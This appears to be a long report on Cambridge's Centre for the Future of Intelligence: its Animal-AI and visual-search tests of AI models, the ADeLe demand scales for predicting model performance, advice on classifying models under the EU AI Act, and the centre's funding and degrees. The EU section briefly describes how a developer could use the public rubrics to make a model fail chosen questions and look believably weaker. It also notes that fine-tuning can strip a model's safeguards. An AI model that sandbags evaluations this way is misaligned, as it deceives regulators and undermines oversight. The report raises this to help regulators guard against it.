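*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) introduced a third version of the software, and an updated account appeared in *Behavior Research Methods* in 2025. Animal-AI 3 has buttons, food dispensers, signs, and rewards that grow or decay. Human players can play as a hedgehog, a panda or a pig, which helps keep children interested.

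The new objects let researchers copy more kinds of experiments. In the best-known one, a rat learns to press a lever for food. In the simulated version, Dreamer-v3 learned to press a button, and it learned better when its starting position was right in front of the button at first and then gradually further away. PPO did no better than chance.

The team also tried both algorithms on the original 900 tests. They trained the agents on one version of every task, an advantage nobody had in 2019. Dreamer-v3 would still have come 25th of 64 in the Olympics, and PPO 61st, one place below an agent that moved at random. Compared with random movement, the odds of passing a test were about six times as high for Dreamer-v3, about 20 times as high for Trrrrr and ironbar, and 47 times as high for children.

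Lack of practice doesn't fully explain this. The Dreamer-v3 agent trained for 25 million steps, more than ironbar's 20 million, though Trrrrr trained for 70 million. The 2019 leaders had spent months designing lessons for their agents, whereas the newer agents worked through the levels in order. The result therefore reflects the teaching as much as the algorithms, and Voudouris and colleagues expected better training to raise the scores.

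### Language models in the arena

All these agents had learned in the arena. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) instead tested language models there, with no special training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same 40 tasks that the children had played.

At each turn the model received a picture of what the agent could see and a report of its remaining health. It replied with commands to move forwards or backwards a certain distance or turn by a certain angle, and could also write down its reasoning. The program carried out the commands and sent the next picture. Each model tried every task three times, so it had 12 attempts at each level.

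The models passed some tests on the two easiest levels and very few on the harder ones. They never did better than the ten best agents from 2019, and the children were well ahead. The researchers then added a worked example with pictures, similar to the video the children had watched, and repeated the first three levels. The example made little difference overall, though GPT-4o improved on two levels and Gemini got worse on two.

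These scores are for models from 2024 and do not show what current models can do. They are hard to interpret even for the 2024 models. A model that turned all the way around saw nothing during the turn, so it could miss food at its side. Models often lined up slightly wrong and narrowly missed the food. They could also send at most 30 sets of commands per test, while the children steered continuously.

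Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledged that the difficulty of steering may have hidden the models' reasoning. Experimenters can take basic movement for granted in animals, but not in these models. A model's failure to find hidden food is therefore evidence about object permanence only if the same model can reach food in plain sight, as in the control versions of the cup and grid tasks.

### Tests of visual search

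One way to avoid the steering problem is to test sight alone. Psychologists have long used visual search, in which a person looks for one item among many. A red square among blue squares seems to "pop out", and people find it just as quickly no matter how many blue squares there are. Finding a red square among blue squares and red circles takes longer with every item added. The usual explanation is that people detect a single feature across the whole scene at once, but need attention to combine two features.

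In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) gave such tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B, which all accept pictures as well as text. The models had to identify which quarter of a picture contained the target, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For comparison, 90 people saw the pictures only briefly, so they made enough errors for the researchers to compare accuracy instead of speed.

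GPT-4o behaved most like the human participants:

- **Size:** It found a clearly larger circle 83% of the time, and adding up to 49 other circles made almost no difference. When the circle was only slightly larger, it succeeded 43% of the time and did worse as the picture filled up.
- **Colour and shape:** It had to find a 2 among as many as 99 5s, or the reverse. If the target had its own colour, it was right 85% of the time regardless of the number of digits. If it had to rely on shape, or on shape and colour together, its accuracy fell as the number rose.
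- **Lighting:** It looked for a ball lit from the opposite direction to the rest. It found 73% of those lit from below and 55% of those lit from above. People also notice the former more easily, probably because light normally comes from above.

Claude showed some of the same patterns less clearly, and Llama did poorly on most of the tests, so "human-like" fairly describes only one model's results.

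The researchers also gave GPT-4o extra training on finding a digit by its shape. A hundred examples helped a good deal, even in pictures more crowded than any it had trained on. The improvement carried over to finding a T among Ls, but not to searches that combined shape with colour. The model had learned more than the exercise itself but not a general ability to search, which a test on the exercise alone could not have shown.

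Similar patterns don't prove that people and models see the same way. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) had already connected such tests with the "binding problem", the difficulty of keeping track of which features belong to which object. A model might share that difficulty with people, or it might lose accuracy because small shapes blur together in a crowded picture.

*Human-Like Attention?* (2026), a newer comparison of people and multimodal models, points out that human search is limited by poor peripheral vision and the need to move the eyes. A model that receives the whole picture in equal detail has neither limit. Burden and colleagues also tried only a few wordings of the instructions, and all three of their main models date from 2024.

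### Do animal tasks matter for systems trained on text?

Mecattaf and colleagues think they do, because developers increasingly use language models to control things. A written question about a hidden cup already contains the relevant facts, whereas in the arena the model has to pick them out itself and act in time. A model may also have been trained on many texts about object permanence, including descriptions of the standard experiments, and could repeat the right answer without being able to use it. The 900 original tests have been public since the competition, so current models might have been trained on those too, but researchers can generate thousands of new layouts, which is much harder with a fixed list of questions.

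The strongest reason for doubt is that abilities don't build on one another in these systems as they do in animals. Children learn that hidden toys still exist long before they learn algebra, so a child who hadn't learned this would be unlikely to know algebra. A language model can do university mathematics and still steer past a green ball. Its success or failure in the arena therefore implies very little about how well it will write software or summarise a contract.

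The tasks are much more relevant to a robot or a self-driving car, which has to remember a pedestrian who has stepped behind a van. But the arena is a simplified world of coloured balls and blocks, and good results in it might not carry over to a street. Researchers could check by testing a dozen or more models in the arena and on written questions about physical objects, then recording how often each failed when it controlled a real robot. If the arena scores did not predict those failures better than the written answers did, there would be little reason to use the more expensive arena tests.

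The methods of comparative psychology are also useful outside the arena. Someone testing a model on legal questions can change the names and the order of the facts, include an easier version that needs everything except the legal reasoning, and check how well a crude rule would do. These precautions help show what a score means, but they don't put different tasks on a common scale. Some of the same researchers later developed difficulty scales for language models to do that.

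## General scales for measuring what AI models can do

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1 model had scored 79.8% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to show the limits of average scores. A user who knows the score still can't estimate R1's chance of solving a particular AIME problem, even an obviously easy one. The score is also a poor guide to how R1 would do in another contest.

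Zhou and colleagues proposed rating questions and models on the same 18 scales, so that people can compare what a question demands with what a model can do. Seven of the 25 authors belonged to CFI: Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Seraphina Zhang, Jonathan Prunty, John Burden, José Hernández-Orallo and Lucy Cheke. Zhou and Hernández-Orallo were also affiliated with the Polytechnic University of Valencia, and Zhou with Microsoft Research Asia. Most of the others came from those two institutions, the American testing organisation ETS, universities such as Princeton and Carnegie Mellon, and other Cambridge departments.

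The preprint appeared in March 2025, and *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* says the University of Cambridge led the work, whereas Microsoft's *ADeLe* credits the method to Microsoft researchers working with Princeton and Valencia.

### What an average hides

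Two years before the preprint, *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) argued against relying on averages. Five of its 16 authors worked at CFI. Its main example was a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A breakdown of the results showed that the program misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

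An average also depends on the choice of questions. If the same program were tested only on light-skinned faces, its accuracy would rise sharply, though the program itself would be no better. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, has a similar problem. Its overall score gives a task about sports as much weight as one about cause and effect, and few people who quote the score have considered whether that makes sense.

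Breaking down an AI system's results can change how people decide to use it. In one study, an AI system was better overall than six radiologists at finding breast cancer, but it missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the averages might replace its radiologists, even though the individual cases give it good reason to use them alongside the AI system.

Outsiders can rarely do this kind of analysis, because they need to know how the system did on each item. Burnell and colleagues cited a finding that only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences and journals fully reported their results. They made four recommendations:

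- Report performance separately for features of the problem that might affect it, and explain any averaging.
- Design benchmarks to test specific abilities, and vary the important features systematically.
- Publish every system's result on every item.
- Publish the items' labels and other details, so that others can do their own analyses.

This takes time and money, because someone has to label thousands of items. Anyone who divides the data into enough small groups will also find some differences by chance. Researchers may also fear that rivals will use their data first or find faults in their systems. A later position paper, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, makes much the same request and presents an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 items. The archive shows that sharing on this scale is possible, but the need for such a paper suggests that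 it has not become normal practice.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Zhou, Burden, Burnell, Cheke and others, argues that when mistakes are serious, knowing where a system will fail matters more than raising its average performance in ways nobody can predict. Suppose one medical program is right 90% of the time but makes its errors at random, and another is right 80% of the time but fails only on a type of case that doctors can recognise in advance. A hospital could pass those cases to a doctor and use the second program safely for the rest.

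People are bad at making such predictions unaided. Zhou and colleagues cite an exercise by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini in which people did only slightly better than chance at guessing which questions GPT-4 would answer correctly. Researchers therefore began to build "assessors", separate programs that examine a question and estimate whether a given model will succeed, before the model tries it. In a 2022 experiment, a small assessor predicted nearly half of a larger model's failures. But most assessors relied on features of the text that nobody could interpret, and they did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of question.

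### Eighteen scales and their rubrics

Zhou and colleagues wanted features that people could understand and that applied to any question. They adapted an earlier list of abilities that drew on human psychology, AI and research on animal minds, and added scales for knowledge and for other things that make a question hard.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | Attention and search; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; forming concepts and abstractions; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and doesn't know; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
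| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; formal sciences such as mathematics; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality; volume |

Atypicality is how unlikely the question, or one like it, is to have appeared in books or on the internet. It matters because a model may answer a familiar question from memory. Volume reflects the time a competent person would need. Ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get entirely right than one sum, although they require no more mathematical ability.

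A nineteenth measure, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options. Zhou and colleagues keep it separate from the 18 scales because it describes the question's format rather than something a model needs to be good at.

Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), and has a rubric that describes every level and gives three examples. On the attention scale, "Is Madrid the capital of Spain?" is at level 0, finding the one blue car in a car park full of red ones is at level 1, and finding all the vowels in a sentence is at level 2. A question can be high on one scale and low on another. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting that Sally will look in the basket requires understanding that she wrongly believes the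 marble is still there. This prediction may be at level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The levels are meant to be comparable across scales. As a rule of thumb, a question is at level 3 if at least 95% of random groups of 1,000 people would include someone who could answer it. The group size rises to 10,000 for level 4 and 100,000 for level 5. For knowledge, the five levels correspond roughly to primary school, middle school, secondary school, a first degree and postgraduate study.

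Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales. For each rating, GPT-4o received the scale's rubric and the question, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, on subjects that included chemistry, law-school admission, Olympiad mathematics, medical calculations and reasoning about time. Zhou and colleagues called the rated collection ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels".

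### Reading an ability from a curve

To measure a model, researchers run it on all the questions and mark each answer right or wrong. For each scale, they then plot the model's success rate against the level of demand. A question that needs hard logic may also need advanced chemistry, and a failure might be due to either, so they limit which questions count at each level. At level 3 of the logic scale, for example, they count only questions at level 3 for logic and no higher than 3 on any other scale.

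They then fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

P(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here P(d) is the chance of success at demand level d, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. The model's ability, a, is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, because the exponent is zero when d equals a.

Take an invented model with an ability of 4 for logical reasoning and a slope k of 1.5. These are its chances of success:

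| Demand for logic | k(d − a) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.5 | 99% |
| 2 | −3.0 | 95% |
| 3 | −1.5 | 82% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 18% |

An ability of 4 therefore doesn't mean the model can reliably answer questions at level 4. Someone who needs it to be right at least 95% of the time should use it only for questions up to level 2.

Strictly, Zhou and colleagues define ability as the area under the curve from zero upwards. For the invented model, this area is also 4, because the curve starts close to 100%. The definition matters more for weak models, some of which fail many of the easiest questions, and it has the advantage of never giving a negative result.

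A model's ability score, unlike its average, should barely change when the mix of questions changes. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, scored 62% on the 3,785 questions that Zhou and colleagues used to measure its knowledge of natural science, and its ability score was 4.3. If they had included each level-5 question 500 times, its average would have fallen below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability score would have stayed the same.

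Psychologists have used similar curves for decades in item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of questions together with the ability of the people who answer them. The estimates depend on who takes the test. That works reasonably well for people, whose abilities as a population change slowly, but AI models change every few months. Zhou and colleagues use the rubrics to fix the demands in advance, so they can measure one model without results from any other.

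### What the tests and the models turned out to be like

The preprint covers 15 models: six from OpenAI, five from Meta's Llama family and four small ones that DeepSeek made by training other models on R1's answers. Their average scores ranged from 10% for Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model, to 84% for OpenAI's o1.

Zhou and colleagues first used the ratings to examine the benchmarks. A good test of logical reasoning should include easy, medium and hard logic questions, and should require little other ability or knowledge. Many of the benchmarks did not meet one or both of these standards. A set of civil-service examination questions meant to test logic also made considerable demands on most other scales, so a model could fail it for reasons unrelated to logic. Three tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty, so they could not distinguish well between models of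 different ability. Most benchmarks required no understanding of other minds, and the researchers had only about 300 questions to measure it with.

The models had different strengths and weaknesses, which an average score would hide. Larger models had much more knowledge. "Reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, were clearly better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at identifying relevant information and understanding other minds, though this last result is based on only 300 questions. In both families of models that came in several sizes, the largest model was little better than the second-largest on nearly every scale.

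### Predicting the next answer

The simplest way to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly is to compare the model's ability with the question's demand on each scale. If a model has an ability of 2 for natural science and a question demands 4, the model will probably fail, and the gap explains why. Zhou and colleagues tried turning this comparison into a formula. They put the gap on each scale into a standard logistic curve, then combined the resulting probabilities, along with a probability for guessing, in a type of average.

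An invented example with just three scales, and no allowance for guessing, illustrates the difficulty:

| Scale | Model's ability | Question's demand | Chance of success on this scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 5 | 3 | 88% |
| Formal sciences | 4 | 1 | 95% |
| Natural sciences | 2 | 4 | 12% |

The ordinary average of the three chances is 65%. The geometric average, which gives more weight to low values, is 46%. Both are probably much too high, because good logic won't help a model that has never learned the necessary chemistry. In the study, a kind of average that falls between these two best separated successes from failures, but its estimates of the probability of success were often far off.

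They preferred a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. They trained one for each model, using every question's 18 demands, its unguessability, and whether the model answered it correctly. The forest can learn, for example, that a high demand for chemistry outweighs everything else. Once trained, it can estimate the model's chance of success on a new question from that question's ratings alone.

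They compared it with two assessors that worked from the text of the question. One used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a small Llama model they trained to predict success. In the table, the first figure is the chance that an assessor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The second is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, and should be close to zero. Both are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the stronger ones.

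| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.84 / 0.04 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.79 / 0.08 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 / 0.04 | 0.48 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on the ratings were no better than the Llama assessor's at separating successes from failures, though their probabilities were more accurate. Training took four seconds for each model, not counting the work of rating the questions, compared with 300 hours on a specialised chip for the Llama assessor. On new benchmarks, where predictions are most useful, those based on the ratings were clearly better.

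The lead was much smaller for reasoning models. For GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, the demand ratings scored 0.83 on new benchmarks and the trained Llama model scored 0.74. For o1, which does, the scores were 0.71 and 0.70. Today's leading models are more like o1 in this respect, so the average in the table probably overstates how well the method would work on them. The demand ratings still gave better probability estimates for o1, with a typical error of under 2 percentage points, compared with nearly 10 for the Llama model.

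Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard questions. If o1 gets nearly everything right, an assessor has few failures to learn from. This is plausible, but they haven't yet shown that harder questions would solve the problem. They could test this by publishing predictions for a new reasoning model on a new benchmark before anyone has run the model on it.

Much of the predictive power also comes from a few scales. A forest that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability scored 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. One that used the six most informative measures did almost as well on new benchmarks as one that used all 19. The full set is therefore more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

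### Can a language model rate the questions?

In this study, GPT-4o rated the questions, removed those it classified as faulty or ambiguous, helped to grade the answers, and was one of the 15 models tested. An error in its assessment of what a question required would affect everything that followed.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the authors rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale, with three people rating each question. When their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the question until they agreed. GPT-4o's agreement with the group's final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good, and was 0.75 on the worst scale. The raters' agreement with one another before their discussions was similar, at 0.83.

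However, all five raters had co-written the study, and outsiders might understand the rubrics differently. The raters also admitted that some questions were beyond their expertise. Neither they nor GPT-4o could be expected to judge accurately the difficulty of a problem they have no idea how to solve, and hard problems matter most for measuring the best models.

Zhou and colleagues reply that there is no correct set of ratings to compare against, and that human ratings shouldn't be treated as one. They argue that the predictions are independent support for the ratings, because ratings that had little to do with real difficulty could not predict success on unfamiliar benchmarks. This is a good answer to the charge that the ratings are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that each scale measures what its name suggests. A rating for "critical thinking" might predict failure only because it rises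 with general difficulty.

The researchers used two models as graders, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and removed about 12% of the remaining questions because the graders had not clearly agreed about GPT-4o's answers. This left GPT-4o with unusually few doubtful grades, which probably helped its results and may partly explain why it was the most predictable of the 15 models.

### Do human scales fit machines?

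The scales measure AI models against a list of abilities that comes largely from the study of humans and animals. Critics could object that questions hard for people may be easy for a language model, and vice versa. Zhou and colleagues dropped human concepts they thought unhelpful for AI, such as working memory and processing speed, and kept those they considered meaningful for both humans and AI. Success fell as demand rose on most of the scales, so the human idea of difficulty has some bearing on these models.

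The main alternative to choosing scales in advance is to look for patterns in many models' scores and name the underlying abilities afterwards. One team that did this in 2023 found three abilities, while another soon found only one, most likely because it had studied a different set of models. Scales chosen in advance are more stable, but they can miss an ability that is important in machines and has no counterpart in people.

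The numbers also look slightly more precise than they are. Zhou and colleagues wanted level 4 to represent twice the demand of level 2, as four metres is twice two metres, but their curve gives a clear meaning only to differences between levels, not to ratios. In the formula, each extra level divides the odds of success by the same amount, about 4.5 for the invented model above, while doubling the demand has no fixed effect.

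### What happens when models outgrow the scales?

Benchmarks become less useful when the best models get nearly everything right. The scales were meant to avoid this by having no upper limit, but the first version stops at 5+ and has few good questions at that level. The best models' success rates there were still well above 0%, so the data didn't show the difficulty at which those rates would fall to 50%.

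Zhou and colleagues filled the gap by assuming that every curve falls to zero success at level 20, and they gave that imaginary point half the total weight in the calculation. The assumption makes little difference to the score of a model that fails most questions at level 5, but it largely determines the score of one that succeeds at most of them. Some of the abilities above 5 in the preprint are therefore rough extrapolations, and the problem will be worse for the much stronger models that companies have released since.

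To remedy this, they propose a second rubric, from 5 to 10+, for questions that the first one places at the top. They would also add harder questions, some of them from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark written by experts. Existing scores would hardly change, because older models would fail nearly all the new questions. But level 10 would require a group of ten billion people, more than are alive. The definition can't rank problems that nobody can solve, so the scales would need some other basis at that point.

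Other gaps are easier to fill. The first version covers only text, and includes little that resembles the work of an AI agent, which may have to carry out a long task and adapt as circumstances change. It also measures what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. In the forum post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the study's secondary authors is most enthusiastic about extending the method to these tendencies, or "propensities", because this could help test whether a model is safe. That would need a different sort of scale, since more of a tendency is not always better. For example, a model may be dangerous if it always takes risks, but useless if it never does.

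Others have used the scales to save money on testing. *Scales++* (2025) describes how to choose a small but informative part of a benchmark using GPT-4o's ratings on 16 of the scales, leaving out atypicality and volume. Zhou and colleagues had made a shorter version of their own collection, 6,179 questions long, that gave nearly the same profiles as the full one.

### Classifying models for the European Union

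The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and further duties on those whose models *Article 51* classes as having "systemic risk". The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. It doesn't specify how much generality is significant or how to measure it.

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ calculations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. Computing power is only an indirect measure of generality, because training a narrow model can also take a lot of it.

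Burden, Pacchiardi, Fernando Martínez-Plumed of Valencia and Hernández-Orallo offered a more direct approach in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025), written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. According to the Joint Research Centre's summary (2025), they suggest using ADeLe to measure a model's abilities in several domains, then combining the scores into a single measure of generality. They tried this on existing models and advised on how to choose the measure and the threshold.

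The law needs a yes or no answer, so Burden and Hernández-Orallo recommended a single number, although they had signed the article in *Science* against relying on averages. Officials can still examine the full profile. The result depends heavily on how the scores are combined. Suppose one model has an ability of 4 in each of four domains, while another has 6 in two domains and 2 in the others. Both have an ordinary average of 4, although the first is more general. The geometric average fits the wording of the Act better because it is 4 for the first model and about 3.5 for the second.

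Their other study for the Commission concerned modified models. Under the July guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the original maker's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists changes in behaviour as one of the new studies' subjects. Behaviour could be a better guide than computing power, because a small amount of extra training can sometimes remove a model's safeguards. Comparing a model's ability profiles before and after modification would show a gain in skill, but might not show a new willingness to help with something harmful.

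The Joint Research Centre published six outside studies in October 2025, including these two. The studies are "expected to inform" work under the Act, according to its *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025), but they don't necessarily represent the Commission's position. The Commission is not obliged to replace a count of calculations with a test of abilities.

If it did, some companies would have a reason to make their models do badly on the test. Zhou and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could use the public rubrics to choose which questions a model should get wrong, so that it looks believably weaker. A count of calculations is harder to manipulate, though a company could still misreport it. Regulators could keep some questions secret, but a developer could use the rubrics to train a model to recognise demanding questions it has never seen. The Commission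 would therefore probably need both measures, and would have to investigate any model whose abilities looked surprisingly low for the computing power behind it.

The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the Commission to a model that may pose a systemic risk. An alert has to give reasons, and an ability profile could supply some of them. For example, the profile would show whether a model had become much better at chemistry or at understanding people, whereas a higher average score would not show which abilities had improved.

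## Teaching, staff and money after the founding grant

Three of the 60 members of the European Union's scientific panel on AI, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Pacchiardi and Hernández-Orallo, work at CFI, according to the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Future of Intelligence AI panel members announced*. The Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), the Cambridge institute that now contains CFI, reported this in July 2026. The tenth anniversary of the centre's opening was three months away, so the ten-year core grant was close to its end.

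By then CFI had three degrees of its own, several outside funders and a few lecturing posts. Fees from one of the degrees may bring in more each year than the core grant did. But the core grant paid for the centre itself, while nearly all the newer money is tied to teaching or to research on a particular subject.

### What £10 million could pay for

The core grant provided £1 million a year for four universities. Cambridge presumably received more than an even share of £250,000 a year, because it ran the centre.

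A new postdoctoral researcher at CFI earned between £37,694 and £46,049 a year in 2026, according to the University of Cambridge job advert *Postdoctoral Research Associate In Digital Minds (Fixed Term)* (2026). If pension and national insurance contributions add about 30%, each researcher costs the university £49,000 to £60,000 a year, and £1 million would pay for 17 to 20 researchers for a year and nothing else. CFI also needed directors, administrators, travel and workshops, so the ten or so posts that Ó hÉigeartaigh expected in 2015 were realistic. British prices then rose by more than a third over the decade, so a fixed sum bought less each year.

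The Leverhulme Trust has since set up more centres and plans another five, again with up to £10 million each. It expects each new centre to support 40 to 50 academics, according to Times Higher Education's *£100 million investment ‘shows confidence’ in blue-sky research* (2025). Over ten years, the grant would provide at most £25,000 a year per person, well below a researcher's salary. The number makes sense only if it includes people with other funding, or if it counts everyone who works at the centre during the ten years. For example, fifty researchers staying two years each would average ten at a time.

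The host university also has to pay. Anna Vignoles, the Trust's director, explains in *Research funding requires research capacity* that the Trust does not cover overheads, the general costs of research such as buildings, heating, libraries and personnel offices. Every grant therefore needs a contribution from the university that receives it. Vignoles was describing the Trust's policy in 2025, and the terms of the 2015 award may have differed. But the University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027*, a guide for its own applicants, warns that earlier Leverhulme centres needed "significant in-kind contributions" from the departments involved. Such contributions can include office space and permanent staff time.

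Cambridge was therefore probably a funder of CFI from the beginning, even if it never gave the centre any cash. For the same reason, a larger charity grant can cost the university more. Vignoles acknowledges the problem and notes that British universities subsidise research from other income, including international students' fees. CFI later began to bring in such fees itself.

### Grants for single projects

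The largest project grant with a published figure came from Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation. In February 2022 the foundation awarded €3.8 million to Cambridge and the University of Bonn for a project called Desirable Digitalisation, according to the University of Bonn's *Researching Ethical AI* (2022). Stephen Cave led it with Markus Gabriel, a philosopher at Bonn. The project started that April with a core team of 17 researchers and was planned to last five years.

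Cambridge's share was €1.9 million, according to I-Connect007's *Cambridge Awarded €1.9M to Stop AI Undermining ‘Core Human Values’*. That is €380,000 a year, or about £320,000 at the exchange rate of the time, for one project. This is about a third of the core grant's annual average, and Cambridge did not have to divide it with three other universities as it did the core grant.

The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act and wanted AI to be "human-centric". Researchers on the first part of the project asked what "human-centric" could mean when cultures have different ideas of what a human being is. They also asked how past injustices affect present technology, and planned to work with teams in Asia and Africa. In the second part, researchers and companies were to develop ways to design AI with justice and sustainability in mind. Aimee van Wynsberghe led Bonn's side of this work,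 and CFI planned toolkits and training for developers.

The subject suited people whom CFI already employed, such as Dihal, Drage and Mackereth. A centre with an established team can make a stronger case for its next project, which is the main advantage of having had a core grant first. But the project's Mercator money runs out in spring 2027, about six months after CFI's tenth anniversary, so the centre faces the end of two major grants within a year.

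Project money also funds some very small jobs. In June 2025 CFI advertised for a research assistant to work on Desirable Digitalisation for one day a week. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant in AI Policy and Design Practice (Part Time, Fixed Term)* (2025) lists a full-time salary of £32,546 to £35,116, so the successful applicant would earn about £7,000 a year at most. That might suit a doctoral student, but it is too little to live on.

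Other researchers have found their own funders. Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropic organisation, pays for Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska's study of how different cultures imagine immortality in the age of AI, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant (Fixed Term)*. The project extends her work on chatbots that imitate the dead. Because it depends on her, the funding might move with her if she went to another university.

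### Degrees and their fees

CFI's first degree was the Master of Studies (MSt) in AI Ethics and Society. *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of ITH, describes it as Britain's first master's degree in the ethics of AI. The course is part-time and lasts 22 months, so that people can take it without giving up their jobs. Students spend four separate weeks in Cambridge and do the rest online.

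CFI teaches the course with Professional and Continuing Education, the part of the university that runs courses for adults. They plan for about 65 students per cohort and receive about four applications for each place, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI*.

For the cohort that started in September 2025, the University of Cambridge set the fee for the whole course at £24,894 for home students and £37,332 for overseas students. The total for all 65 students would be about £1.6 million if they all paid the home fee, £2.4 million if they all paid the overseas fee, and £2 million if they were evenly split. The university would collect that amount annually if a cohort of this size started every year. Even the lowest total is well above the £1 million a year from the core grant. Fees have since risen by 5%, to about £26,100 and £39,200 for the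 22 months, based on the annual rates in Mastersportal's course listing, *AI Ethics and Society*.

CFI cannot spend all of this money on research. The partner department and the central university presumably take a share, some students may receive bursaries, and it costs money to teach the students and to supervise and mark 65 dissertations of 15,000 words. If CFI received half of £2 million, it would have as much money as the core grant provided, but it would have to pay for the teaching before spending any of it on research.

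The syllabus draws on much of the centre's research. Students compare human, animal and artificial intelligence, the subject of the Kinds of Intelligence programme. They also study fairness, privacy and how near-term and long-term concerns relate, and later learn methods from philosophy, literary studies and forecasting. Researchers can teach from their own work, which makes the course cheaper to run than one on an unfamiliar subject. The course also gives them a critical audience of people who use or build AI. Dorian Peters, an associate director of CFI, said in 2023 that the students included senior staff from most of the major technology companies, along with lawyers, artists, journalists and National Health Service employees.

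By November 2023 CFI had also launched an MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms, a nine-month, full-time course. The fee for home students starting in October 2026 was £20,589, according to Postgraduate Search's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms*. Students take an introductory module and at least four others, and write two essays and a dissertation.

The MPhil covers an unusually wide range of subjects. The Centre's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms* lists, among its sample questions, whose values developers build into AI systems and whether AI could cause an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves. Essays are not tied to particular modules, so one student can concentrate on catastrophic risk and another on colonialism and technology, but both take the same core module. The course is a small practical test of the founders' belief that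 these subjects belong together.

Jai Patel, who took the MPhil in 2023–24, went on to a full-time job at the AI Safety Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI. He credited the people he met and the degree's "signal" to employers. CFI chose this example for its own publicity, so it doesn't show what most graduates go on to do.

For several years CFI had no PhD programme, and an earlier course page from the University of Cambridge told MPhil students who wanted a doctorate to apply to another faculty. CFI now has a PhD in AI and Society. Applications opened in September 2026 for students starting in October 2027, according to the University of Cambridge. Doctoral students typically spend three or four years on a subject, longer than many postdoctoral contracts last. The PhD also lets CFI supervise doctoral students in AI policy, law and ethics without first persuading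 a philosophy or law faculty that the topic belongs there.

### Posts for people who teach

A degree that runs every year needs long-term teachers, but CFI began by hiring on short contracts. In 2024 it advertised a post for an assistant teaching professor lasting "12 months in the first instance", according to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (CFI) (Fixed Term)*.

It then advertised two assistant professorships, one in ethical design and one in the social science of AI. In October 2025 the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced that Dorian Peters had taken the first and Lucius Caviola the second. They were among six new lecturers, two at each of the institute's three centres. Both posts are probably long-term, since the university labelled the 2024 job "Fixed Term" but did not use that label in the titles of these two.

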